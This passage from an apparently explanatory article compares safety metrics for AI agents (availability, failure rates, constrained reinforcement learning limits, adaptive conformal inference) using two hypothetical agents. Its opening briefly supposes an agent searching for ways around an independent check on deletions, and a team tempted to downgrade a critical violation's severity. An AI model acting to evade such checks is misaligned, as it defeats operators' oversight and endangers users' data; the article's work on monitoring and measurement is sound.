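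If a zero-tolerance rule stops the agent after any critical violation, the team loses money by reporting one and may be tempted to classify it as serious rather than critical. The rule works only if someone outside the team can see the log and decide the severity level.

A budget is more defensible for attempts at a critical violation than for the violation itself. Suppose an independent check reviews every deletion, and A's operator allows the agent ten blocked attempts a month. If the check misses one attempt in a thousand, the operator can expect roughly one completed deletion every eight years. The operator can see blocked attempts increasing and act before anyone loses data. The calculation fails if the agent looks for ways around the check, because its later attempts may then be much more likely to succeed. The operator should therefore stop the agent at once if it repeatedly tries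 to bypass the check, even if some of the budget remains.

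## Comparison with failure rates, recovery times and safety constraints

The fraction of time a system meets its safety threshold doesn't show how severe its failures were, how many there were, or how long each one lasted. Reliability engineers measure the last two directly, and reinforcement learning researchers have developed other ways to limit failures.

### Time to failure and time to recovery

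*Mean time to failure* (MTTF) is the average time a system works before it fails. *Mean time to recovery* (MTTR) is the average time it then takes to work again. Together they determine availability:

availability = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR)

A system that runs for 99 hours and is then down for 1 hour has an availability of 99%. A system that runs for 9.9 hours and is then down for 6 minutes has the same availability, although it fails ten times as often. Availability depends only on the ratio of running time to downtime, so a reader can't work out either time from the percentage.

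A and B differ in this way. Suppose B's 72 violations were consecutive and an unbroken run of violations counts as one failure. A then completes 999 acceptable actions for every failure, and each failure lasts one action. B completes 71,928 acceptable actions and has one failure, which lasts 72 actions. Both have an availability of 99.9%, but B's two figures are 72 times as large as A's.

An operator who knows both times can tell whether a system would improve if its failures ended sooner, as B would, or can improve only by failing less often, like A.

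Measuring recovery time in windows can distort it. In hourly windows, A has an MTTF of 9 hours and B has an MTTF of 719 hours, and both have an MTTR of one hour. But A's MTTR is an hour only because hourly windows can't record a shorter failure. In the log of actions, A recovers in about 36 seconds.

The operator also has to decide what counts as recovery. If A deletes a database and then behaves normally, its behaviour has recovered within a minute, but restoring the data may take a day, and the fault behind the deletion may remain for months. If a single fault caused all of A's violations and recovery means removing that fault, A had 9 good hours followed by 711 hours of failure, so its availability would be about 1%.

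Averages can also hide wide variation here. If half of an agent's copies fail after 1 hour and the other half after 1,999 hours, the MTTF is 1,000 hours, but half of the copies can't finish a day's work. Similarly, nine recoveries of 6 minutes and one of 9.1 hours give an MTTR of one hour.

### Failures per unit of exposure

A failure rate is the number of violations divided by the exposure. A and B both have a rate of 1 violation per 1,000 actions, or 0.1 per hour.

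Unlike the share of clean hours, the rate counts every violation within a bad hour. It is also easy to convert between units of time, since 0.1 violations an hour is 2.4 a day however they cluster. But the rate doesn't show when violations happen, which is why it is the same for both systems.

The failure rate also depends on what counts as one failure. If an unbroken run of violations is one failure, A still has 1 per 1,000 actions, but B has only 1 per 72,000. Counting violations is better for estimating harm, and counting runs is better for estimating how often something new goes wrong. If an operator publishes both counts, readers can calculate the average run length, which is 1 violation for A and 72 for B.

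A single total can also combine violations of very different rules. *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019) therefore proposes counting violations of each safety constraint separately, alongside the total. A deleted database would then appear separately from misfiled documents, with no need to choose severity weights.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues warn that violations will probably be very rare in the logs of real systems, and that operators often take safety constraints for granted without specifying them. Evaluators can't count violations of these unspecified constraints.

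### Time to first failure

A's first violation comes in hour 10 and B's in hour 350. Time to first violation is the most useful comparison when the first failure ends the run. If an operator permanently shut down each agent after one violation, A would complete about 1,000 actions and B about 34,900, and B's other 71 violations would never happen.

Time to first failure does not measure how many violations a system commits or what happens if it keeps running after the first one. B's figure would be the same whether it had committed one violation or 72 in hour 350, and even if it had broken a rule in every later hour.

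One first failure is also weak evidence. If B has a constant hazard, a first failure after 350 hours is compatible with an average time to failure of anywhere from 95 hours to about 19 months. If two agents have the same constant hazard, one will take at least 35 times as long as the other to fail for the first time in about 6% of comparisons, so the difference between A and B could be due to chance.

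Running several copies gives more evidence about the mean time to first violation, provided the evaluator includes the copies that didn't fail. Suppose ten copies run for up to 100 hours each and stop at their first violation. Three stop after 20, 50 and 80 hours, and the other seven run the full 100 hours without a violation. Averaging only the three failures gives 50 hours. But the copies ran for 850 hours in total and had three failures, so if the hazard is constant, the best estimate is 850/3, or about 283 hours.

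### Three ways to limit cost during training

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. In *safe* reinforcement learning, actions also have costs, and the agent must keep these within a limit. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven forms of limit. They differ mainly in whether they restrict the average total cost, the chance of a bad episode or the cost at every step.

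The most popular form limits the expected total cost of an episode:

E[c₁ + c₂ + … + c_T] ≤ d

Here cₜ is the cost of step t, T is the number of steps, and E is the average over the episodes that the agent's *policy* (its rule for choosing actions) could produce. Cost adds up the same way reward does, so a trainer can subtract a multiple of the cost from the reward and train as usual. If each violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, the limit applies to the average number of violations per episode.

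A *chance constraint* limits the probability that anything goes wrong during the episode:

P(no violation in T steps) ≥ 1 − δ

This is the same as setting a target for the compliant fraction, where the units are episodes and the rule is "no violation". It is harder to train for, and Wachi and colleagues report that most researchers use approximations or extra assumptions instead of solving it directly.

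The strictest form requires every step to stay within the limit:

cₜ ≤ ξ at every step, with probability 1

If the cost limit ξ is 0 and each violation has a cost of 1, the constraint allows no violations. According to Wachi and colleagues, constraints that must hold with certainty usually make an agent safer but reduce its reward.

The total cost of an episode can also have a limit that must hold with certainty, and Wachi and colleagues show how to turn this into a limit on each step. The limit at each step is the budget that remains:

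budget after a step = budget before it − cost of the step

If an episode has an error budget of three violations, the agent may commit each of them at any step but must not commit a fourth.

### When good episodes cancel bad ones

A limit on average cost allows low-cost episodes to offset high-cost ones. If episode costs alternate between 0 and 2, the average is 1, so the agent meets an average limit of 1 even though half of its episodes exceed it.

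Yu, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, describe this problem in agents that are still learning. Such an agent uses a new policy in each episode, and its violation is the policy's expected cost minus the budget. If these differences are −1 and +1 in turn, they add up to zero. The alternative is to count only the positive ones:

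hard violation = Σ max(0, expected cost − budget)

Over 100 episodes, the plain sum is 0 and the hard violation is 50. Yu and colleagues note that this kind of oscillation occurs in practice.

Even when the hard violation is zero, some episodes can exceed the limit, because the measure uses each policy's *expected* cost, in which low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. With a limit of 1, for example, a policy may cost 0 in half of its episodes and 2 in the other half. Its expected cost is exactly 1, so its hard violation is zero, but half of its episodes exceed the limit. Only a requirement on the actual cost of each episode rules this out.

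An agent can meet a limit on average cost with almost any fraction of its episodes complying. If its cost is 1.01 in 99 episodes and 0 in the hundredth, the average is just under 1, but only 1% of episodes comply with a limit of 1. If its cost is 0 in 99 episodes and 100 in the last, the average is 1 and 99% of episodes comply. The compliant fraction shows how many episodes exceeded the limit but not by how much, and the average doesn't show how many did.

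### Which limits imply which

Some of these limits guarantee others:

| If this holds | This also holds | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| No step ever contains a violation | Every episode is clean | None |
| Episodes average at most δ violations | At least 1 − δ of episodes are clean | Late violations count as much as early ones |
| At least 1 − δ of episodes are clean | Episodes average at most δT violations | T steps, with at most one violation each |
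| Every episode costs at most d | The average cost is at most d | None |
| The average cost is at most d | At most d/a of episodes cost a or more | Costs are never negative |

The second row is Boole's inequality, which also gave the earlier lower bound of 1 − εT on the share of test episodes without violations, where εT is the expected number of violations per episode.

A system can satisfy the chance constraint and still exceed the average limit, as B does. B averages 0.1 violations per 100-action episode, but 99.86% of its episodes are clean. It would meet a requirement for 99% clean episodes, but its average is ten times a limit of 0.01 violations per episode. A trainer who used the average limit in place of the chance constraint would reject B, which may be the right decision if every violation does harm.

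The condition about late violations matters because trainers often *discount* the future, even though a late violation spoils the episode as much as an early one. With a typical discount factor of 0.99, each step counts 1% less than the one before, so a violation at step 500 has less than 1% of the weight of one at the start.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) calculates how much discounting weakens the guarantee. Without discounting, a suitable limit on total cost guarantees that 99% of episodes are clean. With a discount factor of 0.99, their formula guarantees only 98.3% for episodes of 100 steps and nothing for episodes of 1,000. A trainer can restore the guarantee by tightening the limit. In their experiments with a humanoid robot and a small drone, discounting combined with a smoother cost function nevertheless worked better.

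### Staying within the limit while learning

Many training methods guarantee only that the agent will meet the safety limit once training is complete. That is acceptable when the agent trains in a simulator, but not when it keeps learning while people use it.

Yu and colleagues' method keeps every policy's expected cost within the budget during training, with high probability. It starts from a policy that the trainer knows to be safe, and it deliberately overestimates costs:

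assumed cost = measured average + margin for noisy measurements + margin for uncertain consequences

The agent uses only policies that look safe under these assumed costs. As it gathers data, the margins shrink and it can try more policies. The upper bound on the reward it loses by being careful is inversely proportional to the gap between the budget and the cost of the safe starting policy. If that policy uses 90% of the budget instead of 50%, the bound is five times as large.

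*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) draws many possible models of how the world responds to the agent's actions and requires a policy to satisfy the limit in all of them. With enough models, at least one is probably close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all of them is probably safe in reality. The proof can require many models, but Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer were enough in practice. They too need a policy that is safe from the start.

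Both guarantees apply to expected cost, so an individual episode can still exceed the limit. A trainer who needs 99.9% of episodes to be free of violations has to set the budget low enough for Boole's inequality to guarantee that rate.

### Violation frequency and time to safety

*CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) measures both how often a training method exceeds its cost limit and how quickly it gets back under it. Trainers often penalise cost with a multiplier that rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below. The multiplier reacts late, so the agent swings between being too dangerous and too cautious. To address this, CSPO adds an immediate correction whenever the cost exceeds the limit, and the correction is gentler where a small change to the policy has a large effect on cost.

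Training proceeds in *epochs* of 20,000 steps, and an epoch counts as safe if its average episode cost is at most 25. Belouadah and colleagues define three measures:

- *Violation frequency* is the share of epochs above the limit, ignoring the first 30% of training.
- *Time to safety* is the number of epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within the limit.
- *Reward preservation* is the reward after recovery divided by the reward before it. It would expose an agent that became safe by giving up on its task.

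The detailed results list the number of violations instead of the frequency. These must be counts of epochs, not separate stretches, because one method averages 214.5 violations with a time to safety of 21 epochs, and that many stretches of that length wouldn't fit into the 500 epochs of training. If the counts leave out the first 30% of training, dividing them by the remaining 350 epochs gives the violation frequency.

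On a task with a simulated humanoid, CSPO recovered faster than an older method called CUP but spent more epochs in violation:

| | CSPO | CUP |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs in violation | 101 | 36 |
| Share of epochs within the limit | 71% | 90% |
| Average time to safety | 4.9 epochs | 6.3 epochs |
| Separate violations (approximate) | 21 | 6 |

The last row is the first divided by the third. CUP's violations lasted slightly longer, but it had far fewer of them. CSPO had the shorter time to safety and CUP the higher compliant fraction, so a trainer who looked at only one of these metrics would choose a different method depending on which it was. Compared with five other methods over all nine tasks, CSPO had the shortest time to safety on six and the fewest violations on five.

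These figures describe training, during which the policy keeps changing, so they can't predict how long a finished agent would stay unsafe. They also let low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones, so an epoch with an average cost of 25 can contain many episodes above 25. An operator could still apply the same two measures to a deployed agent by replacing epochs with hours and judging each hour by its violations.

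### Guaranteeing a long-run fraction

The measures discussed so far describe failures after they happen. *Adaptive conformal inference*, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts a system as it runs so that its long-run share of failures approaches a target.

The method builds on conformal prediction, which gives a range of likely answers instead of a single one. A hospital might use it to predict a range for the number of beds needed tomorrow. If new cases resemble past ones, the range contains the true number with a chosen probability, such as 90%. When conditions change, as in an epidemic, that guarantee no longer holds.

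Adaptive conformal inference responds by changing the width of the range after each prediction. Let α be the target share of misses, and let αₜ be the share that the method aims for in round t. A lower αₜ gives a wider range. The update is

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

where errₜ is 1 if the range missed the true value and 0 if it contained it, and γ sets the size of each adjustment. With α = 10% and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and a success raises it by 0.0005. One miss therefore cancels nine successes, which is the ratio that the target requires.

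The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T rounds. The left-hand sides collapse into a single difference:

α_{T+1} − α₁ = γ Σ (α − errₜ)

Dividing by γT gives the exact error:

|share of misses − α| = |α_{T+1} − α₁| / (γT)

The numerator can't grow without limit. When αₜ falls below 0, the range includes every possible answer, so a miss is impossible and αₜ rises again. When αₜ goes above 1, the range is empty, so a miss is certain and αₜ falls. It therefore stays between −γ and 1 + γ, and

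|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ) / (γT)

This holds even if an adversary chooses the data. With α = α₁ = 10% and γ = 0.005, the share of misses is guaranteed to be within 1 percentage point of the target after 18,100 rounds. For a target of 99.9%, the bound would still allow an error of 0.28 percentage points after the 72,000 actions in A's or B's month, nearly three times the permitted 0.1%.

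The method requires feedback on whether each prediction was right. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) leaves αₜ unchanged whenever the outcome remains unknown. An operator can calculate the exact error for rounds with known outcomes, but needs further assumptions to extend the result to the other rounds. Unmonitored hours cause the same problem for a compliant fraction.

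The guarantee also relies on a setting that makes failure impossible. A forecaster can always give a range that includes every possible outcome. The nearest equivalent for an agent is to do nothing or to pass every decision to a person. If the agent can still break a rule in its most cautious setting, the guarantee no longer follows.

### Why bad stretches remain possible

As *Adaptive Conformal Inference through the Lens of Blackwell Approachability* (2025) explains, adaptive conformal inference replaces a guarantee for each prediction with one for the average over all predictions. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* (2023) gives an extreme example. A forecaster that gave an empty range 10% of the time and an unlimited range the other 90% would meet a 90% target exactly, but none of its predictions would be useful.

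The update rule limits how many misses can occur in a row, but the limit can be high. If αₜ is at 10%, about 22 misses in a row will push it to 0, and the next range must include everything. After a long run of successes, αₜ may be close to 1, which allows about 220 misses in a row. A period with few misses therefore makes a longer run of misses possible afterward, just as it leaves more of a monthly error budget unused.

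*Local* measures can reveal such bursts. *conformalForecast* (2026), which describes software for forecasting, warns that correct long-run calibration doesn't imply correct coverage in every local window. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (2026) reports the worst error over all windows of k consecutive predictions:

local coverage error = largest |share of misses in the window − α|

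It uses windows of 100 and 250. If violations count as misses and α is 0.1%, the results for A and B are:

| Window | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 actions | 0.9 points | 71.9 points |
| 250 actions | 0.3 points | 28.7 points |

This is close to MCR, but it also counts windows as errors when they do *better* than the target. That makes sense for a forecast, since ranges that are too wide are less useful. A safety evaluator would count only the windows that do worse.

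Another approach is to enforce the target at every moment instead of only in the long run. *The Price of Hard Coverage Constraints in Online Conformal Prediction* (2026) considers a quota that the total number of misses must never exceed. It points out that even a forecaster with exactly the right chance of a miss will sometimes exceed the quota by bad luck. To prevent this, the forecaster has to widen its ranges when little of the quota remains, which makes them less informative.

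With a quota of 0.1% of the actions so far, B would have been allowed 34 violations at the start of hour 350, and its 35th would have exceeded the quota. An operator who enforced the quota immediately would therefore have interrupted the burst about halfway through. The first 34 violations would still have occurred, because B had built up the allowance over 349 hours without violations.

Tighter control of the long-run share can also make moment-to-moment behaviour less steady. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (Gui, Barber and Ma, 2026) finds that requiring a method's long-run error to shrink quickly can make the chance of a miss oscillate, even when the data are stable and nothing needs correcting. An operator who wants an exact average may therefore have to accept larger swings around it.

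Later methods adapt more quickly to local changes. *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning* describes a *strongly adaptive* method that runs several forecasters covering periods of different lengths and combines their predictions. The method is designed to keep *regret* low in every period, long or short. Regret is the extra loss compared with the best fixed setting chosen in hindsight. Low regret rules out the useless forecaster that alternates between empty and unlimited ranges.

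But low regret in every period doesn't guarantee the target share of successes in every period. The paper notes that, without further assumptions about the data, neither kind of bound implies the other. If every setting would have done badly during some hour, a method can have low regret in that hour and still miss often. These methods recover from a change more quickly, but an operator who needs a limit on violations in each hour still has to enforce that limit separately.

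### The measures side by side

The table shows the measures for A and B, assuming that each violation does one unit of harm and that B's violations are consecutive. The last column shows what would happen if one violation did 10,000 units of harm instead.

| Measure | Question it answers | A | B | Changes with window or episode length? | Changes with one large failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
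| Compliant actions | What share of actions broke no rule? | 99.9% | 99.9% | No | No |
| Clean hours, or a chance constraint on 100-action episodes | How likely is a stretch without a violation? | 90% | 99.86% | Yes, falls with length | No |
| Violations per 1,000 actions | How often does the agent break a rule? | 1 | 1 | No | No |
| Mean time to failure | How long does it work between failures? | 999 actions | 71,928 actions | No, if measured in actions | No |
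| Mean time to recovery | How long does a run of violations last? | 1 action | 72 actions | No, if measured in actions | No |
| Time to first failure | How long until something goes wrong? | Hour 10 | Hour 350 | Hardly | No |
| MCR for one hour | How bad was the worst hour? | 99% | 28% | Yes | No |
| pass^8, with each hour as a run | How likely are eight clean runs of one task? | 20% to 90% | 98.9% | Yes | No |
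| 50% time horizon | At what length are half of episodes clean? | 500 actions | 36,000 actions | No, length is the result | No |
| Expected total cost of 100 actions | How much cost does an episode have on average? | 0.1 | 0.1 | Yes, in proportion | Yes, if cost reflects severity |
| Limit on every step | Did the agent ever break a rule? | Fails | Fails | A longer record is harder to pass | No |
| Local coverage error for 100 actions | How far from the target was the worst stretch? | 0.9 points | 71.9 points | Yes | No |
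| Adaptive conformal inference | Can adjustments hold the long-run share near a target? | Not computable from the log | Not computable from the log | The bound is looser for short records | No |
| Severity-weighted risk per action | How much harm does an action do on average? | 0.001 | 0.001 | No | Yes, rises to 0.14 |
| Expected shortfall for the worst 2.5% of hours | How harmful are the worst hours? | 1 | 4 | Yes | Yes, rises to about 557 for A and 560 for B |
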